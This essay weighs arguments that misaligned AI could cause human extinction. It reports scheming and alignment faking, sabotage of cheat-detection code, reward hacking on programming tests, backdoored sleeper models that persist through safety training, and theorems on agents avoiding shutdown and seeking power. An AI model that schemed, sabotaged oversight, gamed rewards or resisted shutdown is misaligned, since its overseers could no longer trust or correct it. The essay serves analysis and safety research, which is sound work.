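*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) asks what sort of model could settle whether nearly every goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. The paper calls this hypothesis the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is only about extreme optimisation, so it could be true even if no AI ever became powerful enough to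 pursue a goal that far.

They give a typical argument for the hypothesis. We will specify our values imperfectly, because concepts such as "human" and "happiness" are hard to define in terms of physics. An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. Humans can't survive extreme disruption, and a powerful enough agent can get around any restrictions on it.

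A model that tests this argument has to represent each part of it. "Humans" and "harm" can't be basic ingredients of the model, because we would learn nothing about the difficulty of defining harm from a game with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm". The agent has to be able to dismantle nearly everything, and some outcomes have to represent extinction. The agent also needs some way around restrictions, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, or tampering with whatever restricts it. The model's makers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

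The models above don't meet these conditions. "Community well-being" is a basic quantity in the content recommendation example, and the railway AI can't dismantle the railway. The models show that almost perfect agreement between two value functions doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but they are poor evidence about what would happen to actual humans.

It may not be possible to build a better model. For rigorous results, experts must also work out what an agent would do to achieve a given goal, and this gets harder as the model becomes more realistic. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, whether or not it is real. If so, a toy model with a good outcome shouldn't reassure sceptics much either.

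### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace wrote the list of counterarguments that AI Impacts published in 2022. She begins with the case she is going to criticise, which has three clauses:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman AI systems, the outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
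3. If bad goals are the rule among such systems, a bad future is very likely.

The second clause has the same role as Erhardt's line 4, but it concerns the systems people build rather than all possible utility functions, so it doesn't need a measure over an infinite set. Grace lists several reasons people give for it, including the fragility of value and the difficulty of giving an AI any particular goal. Another is that bad goals can be useful for a while. For example, an AI whose only goal was to increase a company's revenue might make the company a lot of money before it became powerful enough to harm everyone else.

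A later version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, adds the assumptions that people will build superhuman AI and will take no special action against the risk. It also weakens the first clause to say that *some* superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. This is easier to defend, but the third clause now begins "if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals". If only a few superhuman systems have goals, most superhuman systems can't have bad ones, so the third clause doesn't apply and the conclusion doesn't follow. The page describes the argument as "suggestive but not watertight".

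Grace objects to the second clause, arguing that slightly wrong values may not be catastrophic. She imagines a distance d between human values and the values of an AI trained to share them. The defender has to show that d will probably be large enough to be catastrophic, and nobody knows how large that is. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, d could be smaller than that.

She thinks Yudkowsky's examples concern the wrong kind of error. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. But AI systems that learn from many pictures of faces almost never produce a face without a nose. If an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned what faces look like, she suspects it would carry them out better than she does. She also says she can't think of a concrete utility function that is close enough to a human one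 to survive extensive training and yet is an absolute disaster.

This objection is strong against the picture of values as a list with an item missing, but weaker against the spiked functions of Cross and colleagues, which match human values everywhere except in a tiny region. A system that generates faces produces typical ones, not the most face-like image possible. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring future is more likely to find one whose score is wrong. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) also argues that the gap between human and AI values could be larger than people commonly acknowledge.

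Grace herself notes that d could be very large if an AI understood its situation and pretended to have the intended values until it was free to act on its own. Counting utility functions cannot show whether training would produce such an AI, because that depends on how training works.

### Is there such a thing as "human values"?

Line 4 compares other utility functions with human values as if human values were a single utility function. Individual people probably don't have one, since their preferences can have gaps and cycles. Grace adds that even one person might arrive at different values after long reflection, depending on accidents of how the reflection went.

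We also can't infer people's values from their behaviour alone. Cross and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal the preferences of an agent that isn't perfectly rational. Someone who keeps smoking might value the pleasure more than her health, or she might value her health more but be bad at acting on it. Her behaviour could be the same in both cases.

This affects how many functions count as hostile. Suppose that, of the ten possible futures, Ann finds only the first two acceptable and Ben only the second and third. If a future has to be acceptable to both of them, only the second qualifies, and the 90% of randomly drawn functions that peak elsewhere are hostile. If it has to be acceptable to at least one of them, the first three qualify, and 70% are hostile.

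The vagueness matters less for extreme outcomes. Almost everyone considers human extinction a catastrophe, so we can usually call a utility function that leads to it hostile without deciding whose values count. Neth's conditions also require very little precision. Minimal Balance requires only that some achievable states are best. Actual Balance requires that we can rank states as better or worse, but the ranking may have gaps as long as every achievable state with the omitted attribute at its lowest is worse than the present.

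Human disagreement about values matters much more for near misses. Suppose an AI creates a peaceful and happy world with no art and very little freedom. Some people would call this a catastrophe and others would be delighted, and there may be no fact about "human values" that settles the question. Someone who claims that the slightest error would destroy almost all value has to say whose values they mean, and why the same reasoning doesn't apply when one human's values are judged by another's.

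We already had reason to restrict line 4 to the functions that training is likely to produce. A more careful version would also avoid the idea of a single human utility function:

*Most of the goals that a powerful AI is likely to end up with, weighted by how likely each of them is, would lead it to make the world catastrophically bad by nearly everyone's values.*

The measure here is the probability that an AI will end up with each goal, so no one has to choose arbitrarily how finely to divide the outcomes.

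## Does training choose an AI's goals unreliably?

In line 8, Erhardt claims that gradient descent is an unreliable way to give an AI its goals. Showing that training misses its exact target is much easier than showing that it produces a goal that is hostile in the strong sense. For example, a developer who wants an honest assistant and gets one that flatters its users has missed the target without creating an AI that would end the world.

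Writers on AI risk usually support line 8 with an argument about how many goals there are and with an analogy to human evolution. They can now also cite experiments on fairly capable language models.

### Counting the goals that pass

The simplest counting argument is that far more possible goals are misaligned than aligned, so training will probably produce a misaligned AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) compares this to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Gradient descent doesn't set parameters at random, just as engineers don't arrange car parts at random.

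Carlsmith therefore counts only the goals that would earn an AI a high reward, meaning a high score on whatever measure the training uses. Suppose developers train an AI to collect gold coins in a series of short games. Four kinds of AI would do well:

- an AI that wants to collect the coins in each game
- an AI that wants something that nearly always goes along with the coins
- an AI that wants the reward itself
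- an AI that wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and collects coins because it expects good results in training to bring it power later

Carlsmith calls an AI of the last kind a *schemer*. Each of the other descriptions fits only a few goals, but a schemer could want paperclips, happiness or almost anything else, as long as it cares about what happens after the game. So there are many more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring AIs of other kinds. Other things being equal, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

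The inference works only if training is equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring goals, which Carlsmith himself doubts. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, then 100 steps of removing schemers would make the odds even. A large training run might have more than a million steps, so the number of possible goals need not be much of an obstacle to avoiding schemers.

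But training can only remove a goal that lowers the score. Imagine 1,000 goals, of which one is the intended goal, 899 lead to lower scores, and 100 belong to schemers that score exactly as well as the intended AI. Training can remove the 899, but the schemers' 100 goals survive alongside the intended one, so the odds are still 100 to 1 against the intended goal however long training lasts.

Much therefore depends on whether schemers score equally well, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why they might not. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to defect, which takes effort it could have spent on the task. Before an AI understands its situation well enough to scheme, wanting paperclips will lower its score whenever it pursues them. A schemer's goal might be simpler, which could free some parameters for other work, but Carlsmith guesses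 that the extra reasoning hurts performance more than the simpler goal helps.

Even a tiny disadvantage could matter. If each training step multiplied the odds of a schemer by 0.9999, a million steps would multiply them by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, more than enough to outweigh initial odds of 10³⁰ to 1 in favor of a schemer. However, gradient descent adjusts one network rather than selecting from all possible networks. If that network is already a schemer, pressure to waste less effort might make it a more efficient schemer.

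Carlsmith relies on what he calls a "hazy" counting argument. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food he prefers. The ratio is some reason to think he ate at a Chinese restaurant, but it doesn't make that ten times as likely, because he may simply like Mexican food better. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks scheming is a possibility to take seriously because a variety of goals could lead to it. He admits this argument is unprincipled and informal. Based on an overall judgement rather than a count, he puts the chance of a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed AI that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

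### Does the count prove too much?

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more ways to overfit, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

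They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets all 992 examples right could give any of those sums as its answer to each of the other problems. Nearly all such functions are useless at addition, yet the network learned to solve new problems.

Networks that overfit badly exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks got fewer than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50% right. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% right, although the bad networks had similar parameters.

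Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. It works for the six sides of a die, because people make dice to land on each side equally often, but not for every position a die could come to rest in, since dice almost never balance on a corner. As with utility functions, the probabilities also depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

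A comment on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives a biological example. Legs are common among animals at least as intelligent as a mouse because natural selection often favours them, even though only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible genomes for such a creature would give it legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that favours harmlessness in the same way.

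Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, and other readers answered Belrose and Pope by counting *networks* instead of functions. Suppose a network consists of 30 on/off switches. Memorising the training examples takes 20 switches and leaves 10 that could be in any position, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks do it. A general rule for addition takes only 8 switches and leaves 22 free, so 2²² (about 4.2 million) networks implement it. If we choose at random among the networks that get the examples right, we are 4,096 times as likely to pick one that implements the rule as one that memorises. This count therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

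The reply answers the parody, but it makes the counting argument depend on simplicity, and nobody knows how many switches a real network would need for "be helpful" or "make paperclips". One reader suggested that the simplest design might leave the goal unspecified and let it depend on whatever random numbers were already in the network. Another expected training to favour simple goals that fit the training tasks, but added that the simplest one might not be the one we want. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) similarly argues that learning a shortcut that agrees with our values on most training examples may take fewer parameters than learning all their exceptions and fine distinctions. This is a good reason to expect goals that are close to the ones we want but not the same, though such goals aren't necessarily hostile.

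A better reply is that the addition network could not scheme. If it tended to answer 7 to every question, it would get the training examples wrong, and gradient descent would correct it. An AI intelligent enough to understand its training could give the right answers until training ended, even if its goal was to produce as many sevens as possible. So the success of ordinary networks on new examples is weak evidence about AIs that understand their training.

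Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to justify such a low number, because that would leave us without an argument either way. They also need evidence that training works against scheming, and they offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. They also say that scheming takes a chain of if-then reasoning that would be hard to fit into a shallow network, and that modern networks behave like collections of shallow ones.

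These considerations matter, but not enough to justify 0.1%. A language model can work through a long chain of reasoning in many short steps by writing it out. And a person without a complicated goal can still behave very differently when the boss leaves the room.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI will have a goal stored separately from the rest of its machinery. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to suggest plans for operations and a second program to choose the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the hospital considered ever more plans, they expect it would eventually choose something silly, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the management. The example shows that a system can optimise the wrong thing very hard and fail without trying to take power. It is weaker evidence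 about an AI that plans for itself and knows what would happen if it sent a threatening email.

### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but it produced people who use contraception, adopt children and play chess. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains how something similar could happen in a network. A model that handles many kinds of input may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising an answer for each one. The standard it uses to judge answers only has to agree with the training measure on the training examples, and it may differ elsewhere.

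Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make this analogy central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a pessimistic speaker says that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in human motivation. People love their children, which used to be closely tied to spreading their genes. That connection has weakened as modern life has given parents more ways to look after the children they have.

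The critics mostly accept that humans have proxy goals, but they deny that gradient descent is enough like natural selection for this to tell us much about AI. Some prefer to compare gradient descent to selective breeding.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it favour? | Leaving more descendants | Traits the breeder wants | A good score on the developers' measure |
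| Who chooses the surroundings? | Nobody | The breeder | The developers, who pick the examples and tasks |
| What does it change? | Genes, which affect behaviour indirectly | Genes | The network's parameters, which produce its behaviour |
| Where do changes come from? | Chance mutations and new combinations of genes | The same, with chosen parents | A calculated adjustment to each parameter |
| Can people correct mistakes along the way? | No | Yes, over generations | Yes, repeatedly during training |
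| Does it select for motives directly? | No, only for their effects | No, only for their effects | No, only for their effects |

The similarity in the last row matters most to the doom argument. All three processes favour whatever produces the right results, so a proxy that produces them can survive. The other rows give reasons to expect gradient descent to bring developers closer to their target.

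Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, stress that evolution can affect behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. They think gradient descent, which adjusts the network itself, is more like human learning than like evolution. They point out that people raised in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will reliably come to share that view.

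People usually pick up the values around them, but upbringing has a biological starting point that a neural network lacks. Comparing training to upbringing also leaves out what happens when someone gains a great deal of power. Many rulers who learned as children that murder was wrong later ordered murders.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* agrees that training can adjust behaviour about as finely as human learning can. But it points out that the human brain has fixed rewards, some of which make it feel good to bully or cheat, while AI developers can decide what to reward. In this respect, developers are more like dog breeders, who have had considerable success. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were deliberately bred for aggression.

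The post also raises the worrying possibility that superintelligent dogs would replace humans with owners who loved them more and never tired of playing with them. The dogs might equally well decide to keep us, but if they didn't, the result could be a catastrophe even though breeders had come close to producing a friend of humanity. An agent whose goals are nearly right can still be hostile in the strong sense if it is powerful enough.

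Another difference is that evolution couldn't simply make us want reproductive fitness, because the human genome contains no concept of it. Large language models can already describe human welfare and their developers' intentions in detail, so training might be able to connect those concepts to what a model pursues. But an AI can understand a goal without adopting it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that gradient descent selects for low error and for features such as simplicity, and has no built-in preference for goals that people would approve of.

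Some critics think evolution succeeded. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that evolution achieved nothing it was selecting for. But success so far is little evidence of what people would do with much more power. If humans could live forever as computer programs, many might be happy to stop copying their genes.

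Other disputes about evolution concern AI capabilities rather than goals. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using human history to predict a sudden jump in what AIs can do. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that rejecting every historical comparison whose mechanism doesn't carry over directly to AI would mean discarding most of them. Evolution is relevant to arguments about goals too, but it is only one case, and its known differences from AI training should make us less confident in it. It supports the claim that training can produce proxies but doesn't show how dangerous they would be.

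### How a trained goal can go wrong

Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can produce an unintended goal.

*Reward misspecification* means that the reward doesn't match what the developers want. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

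*Goal misgeneralisation* means that an AI behaves as intended in training but competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an AI for opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI get more reward. When the researchers later gave it more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. If it had just bumped into the walls, that would have shown a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

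The remedies are different too. Langosco and colleagues also trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games solved the problem. More varied examples can't help in the same way if the reward is wrong, because they would only give the AI more practice at earning that reward.

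Ngo and colleagues think an AI is more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it is consistently correlated with reward. They mention several unintended goals of this kind. Supervisors sometimes reward answers because of their own false beliefs, so an AI might learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It might also come to care about the mechanism that delivers the reward, such as the number its supervisor records. And because many tasks require resources, it might learn to want resources for their own sake.

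None of these goals is a random choice from all possible goals, so this account is more plausible than the simple counting argument. The goals are also more worrying than many near misses, because an AI that wants resources for their own sake competes with everyone for them. But a greedy person can still be unwilling to kill, and each of these goals would likewise have to get stronger, or exist alongside fewer restraints, before it became catastrophic.

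Ngo and colleagues reply that restraints may have loopholes. Suppose an AI has learned to value both honesty and making money, and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. As it considers more ways to make money, it will probably find some that count as honest by its standards but not by ours. Whether it does depends on how strongly it cares about honesty and how hard it searches for ways around it.

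Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says defenders of the argument haven't explained why misalignment would become extreme enough to be dangerous. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that achieving it would outweigh that harm. He says no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to this, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

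He also told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it wouldn't, because its goal would be to save lives. This is good evidence that language models, unlike the literal-minded machines in older stories, can interpret a badly worded goal sensibly. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, because a schemer would give the same answer.

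### Experiments on language models

The difficulty of telling a good AI from a schemer affects both sides. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because training would make an AI act friendly whatever its goals were. By that standard, they say, we could suspect that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, since most possible reasons for sharing biscuits aren't generous.

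If a well-meaning AI and a schemer would both be certain to pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds between them. We might have started out thinking a schemer as unlikely as a colleague who poisons people, and we should still think so after the test, but the result shouldn't reassure anyone who thought a schemer likely. We can trust a colleague not to poison us because we know a lot about where people get their motives. Experiments that change how a model is trained and then look for changes in its behaviour can start to give us similar knowledge about AI.

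*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a very mild case of faulty training. The researchers rewarded models only for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but an answer's position was also a clue to whether it was correct. Nothing in the training data was false or harmful. The reward still shifted the models' behaviour, even on data they had never trained on, and their written reasoning no longer reliably matched the answers they selected. Training missed its target even though every reward was deserved, but a preference for one position on a list is not a hostile goal.

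In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. When they then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including answers saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6%.

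The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. That copy showed no such general misalignment. The model's broader behaviour seems to have changed because of what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than the code itself.

This experiment counts against the claim that training can only produce near misses. Training on a narrow set of bad examples led the model to make statements openly hostile to humanity. But the researchers had deliberately trained it to harm its users, most of its answers were still acceptable, and a model that says AIs should rule may not try to make that happen.

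The result also poses a problem for the counting argument. If training picked a goal at random from a vast space, we would expect the faulty model to favour something strange, such as a universe full of staples. Instead, its output was closer to that of a film villain. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about villains, and it may be easier for training to bring out a character the model has already learned than to create a new goal.

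Another 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, began with a fault that developers could more easily introduce by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program stop early and report success. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where such tricks would work. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on every measure they used.

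When the researchers asked the model to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misalignment remained in longer tasks, where it acted more independently.

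Both figures come from a model that researchers had prepared for cheating, so they aren't estimates for a typical AI. Still, nobody rewarded the model for sabotage. A reward that was wrong in one respect led to hostile behaviour towards the people trying to fix it, which is the step the green tea example leaves out.

Much of the damage was also surprisingly easy to prevent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75–90%. Apparently the model learned less general hostility from cheating when cheating no longer meant breaking the rules. Developers can use this effect, but they first have to notice that something is wrong with the training.

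A hostile goal can survive correction if it doesn't affect the score. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well in training and misbehave when the date suggested that they were in use. Safety training often failed to remove the misbehaviour, particularly in the largest models, because the models did nothing wrong on the training examples and so there was nothing to correct. The researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the study is evidence of how long such behaviour lasts, not of how often it would arise on its own.

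Yudkowsky and Soares also see signs of alien motives in incidents outside these studies, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating, blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that chatbots rarely behave this way.

They have a point about where the behaviour comes from. If training mostly produces motives that resemble human ones, the chance of getting acceptable motives is far higher than one in 10³⁰. But the doom argument doesn't depend on AIs having alien motives. MechaHitler with enough power would be hostile in the strong sense, and a tendency that is rare in conversation can still matter if an AI acts millions of times a day.

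Line 8 can be divided so that the claim about missing the target is separate from the claim about hostility:

*Training will probably give a powerful AI some goals that its developers didn't intend.*

*If a powerful AI has unintended goals, they will probably be hostile in the strong sense.*

The claim about unintended goals has strong evidence from both simple games and language models, and the evolutionary analogy also supports it. The claim about hostility has much less support, because researchers had set up the training in the most worrying experiments to go wrong, and even then the models misbehaved only some of the time. Suppose two readers both give unintended goals a 95% probability. If one thinks such goals have a 5% chance of being hostile and the other thinks 60%, their estimates of the chance of a hostile AI by this route would be about 5% and 57%.

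## Would an AI with the wrong goals seek power over humanity?

An AI that wants only to make paperclips could still be harmless if it is content to use the factory its owners gave it. It becomes dangerous when it tries to take over the things people need, or to stop people from interfering. The doom argument therefore requires a reason to expect an AI with the wrong goals to seek control, and instrumental convergence is supposed to be that reason.

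### Useful, pursued, and pursued too far

Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He claimed that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as forms of power.

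Thorstad points out that the word "implying" joins two different claims. He separates them and adds a third, which is the one the doom argument needs:

- *Goal realisation.* Some things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

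Goal realisation is easy to believe, but goal pursuit doesn't follow from it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives as well as on its usefulness. An AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the milk.

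Agents also have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help him with many things, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The same example shows why catastrophic goal pursuit is an even stronger claim. Most people pursue some money and influence, but far fewer would do serious harm to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. If we learned only that AIs would pursue power about as much as people do, we would have no particular reason to expect a catastrophe.

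Some people answer that gaining power would have few downsides for a superintelligent AI. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the AI's desires, which we shouldn't do if we accept the orthogonality thesis. He is only partly right. How much an AI would mind spending a year on gaining power depends on its desires, but how long it would need and how likely it is to fail depend on its abilities.

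### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Several researchers have tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), studies agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. The paper illustrates its results with a very small world.

The agent starts in a position from which it can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down permanently, and it can't return to choose again. Each room has an entrance, an upper position and a lower position. In the right room, the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower position indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position, but whenever it visits the upper one it has to return to the lower one at the next step.

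A reward function gives a number to each of these eight states. There are infinitely many such functions, so "most" again needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. "Most" reward functions favour an action if, whichever function we start from, at least as many of the resulting functions favour that action as favour any other.

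Suppose a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Of the eight such functions, two make the right room best, two make the left room best, and one makes shutting down best. The other three put the 1 on the starting point or an entrance, where the agent can't stay, so its choice doesn't affect its long-run average. Entering a room is therefore best under four of the functions, and shutting down is best under only one.

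At least as many reward functions favour the right room as favour the left. To prove this, we take any function that favours the left room and swap the rewards of the matching positions in the two rooms. The new function favours the right room, because the agent can do everything there that it could do in the left room. So every function that favours the left room has a partner that favours the right.

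Some functions that favour the right room have partners that favour it too. For example, suppose the upper right position is worth 1, the lower left 0.8 and everything else nothing. The agent should go right and collect 1 at every step. After the swap, the upper left position is worth 1 and the lower right 0.8. But the agent can only be in the upper left position half the time, for an average of 0.5, so it should still go right.

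Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of goals, of the best result the agent can get from there. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards, because the agent can choose the better one and keep collecting it. For a very patient agent, the lower position in the left room comes in between, at 7/12.

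They also prove a more general result about agents that maximise average reward. When such an agent could settle in many other states, most reward functions make it avoid a state it can never leave. Designers often represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual scoring.

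These results are not about power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. They also point out that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others.

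In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner later extended the theorem from optimal agents to a much wider class of decision-makers. The class includes any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, provided that changing its goals would redirect it towards different outcomes. According to the thesis, trained agents will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function *insofar as* they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

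AIs often don't optimise their reward function. One video game AI, for example, learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. We can't work out such an AI's goals by rearranging its rewards.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad raises three challenges to using the theorem in an argument for catastrophe.

His first objection is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It is about agents avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly as a reply to people who say we could switch off an AI that was trying to take over. We would still need to know why it was trying to take over. The theorem's definition of power doesn't help, because an agent has power in that sense if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales.

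This challenge overlooks a possibility. An AI with a harmless goal might decide that the safest way to avoid shutdown was to make sure that nobody could shut it down, which would give it a motive for taking control regardless of what its goal was. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown, but the theorem doesn't show that they would. The two-room world contains no one to fight, and an agent that goes right gives up only what it could have had on the left.

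The second challenge is that the threat might be easy to remove. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of many harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

We can check this with functions that give 1 to a single state. If Dreamland has 100 states, there are now 107 such functions, of which 100 favour Dreamland and only four favour the rooms. We seem to have made the agent safe just by adding states to Dreamland.

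A defender could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it gives up the way of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive. The share of hostile utility functions changed in the same way when we listed nine constitutions separately instead of as one outcome.

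His third challenge is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how it will behave. If an agent assigns a value of 3 to shutting down and at most 2 to anything else, it will shut down. Most rearrangements of those numbers would make it do something else, but the agent acts on the values it actually has.

A defender might say that the agent could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad replies with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

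The third challenge is the most important because it applies to any theorem about "most" goals. However, it doesn't show that a trained AI will have good values.

### Random desires

Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could be. He draws the numbers at random in such a way that no world is expected to satisfy her better than another, each number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and the numbers are independent of one another. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

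If Sia has only two options, whatever they are, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose option A leads to one particular world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of four equally likely worlds. Averaging four random utilities tends to cancel out the extremes, so the expected utility of B or C will usually be close to the average. The expected utility of A varies twice as much, so A is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the utilities follow a bell curve, Sia chooses A about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time.

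The bias is modest, and it doesn't obviously favour seizing power, since a war against humanity might leave a great deal to chance. Gallow also proves that in these one-off choices, if Sia has *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%.

He concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. But his results aren't very comforting either, because if taking over the world were one of three options open to Sia, she would choose it at least a quarter of the time.

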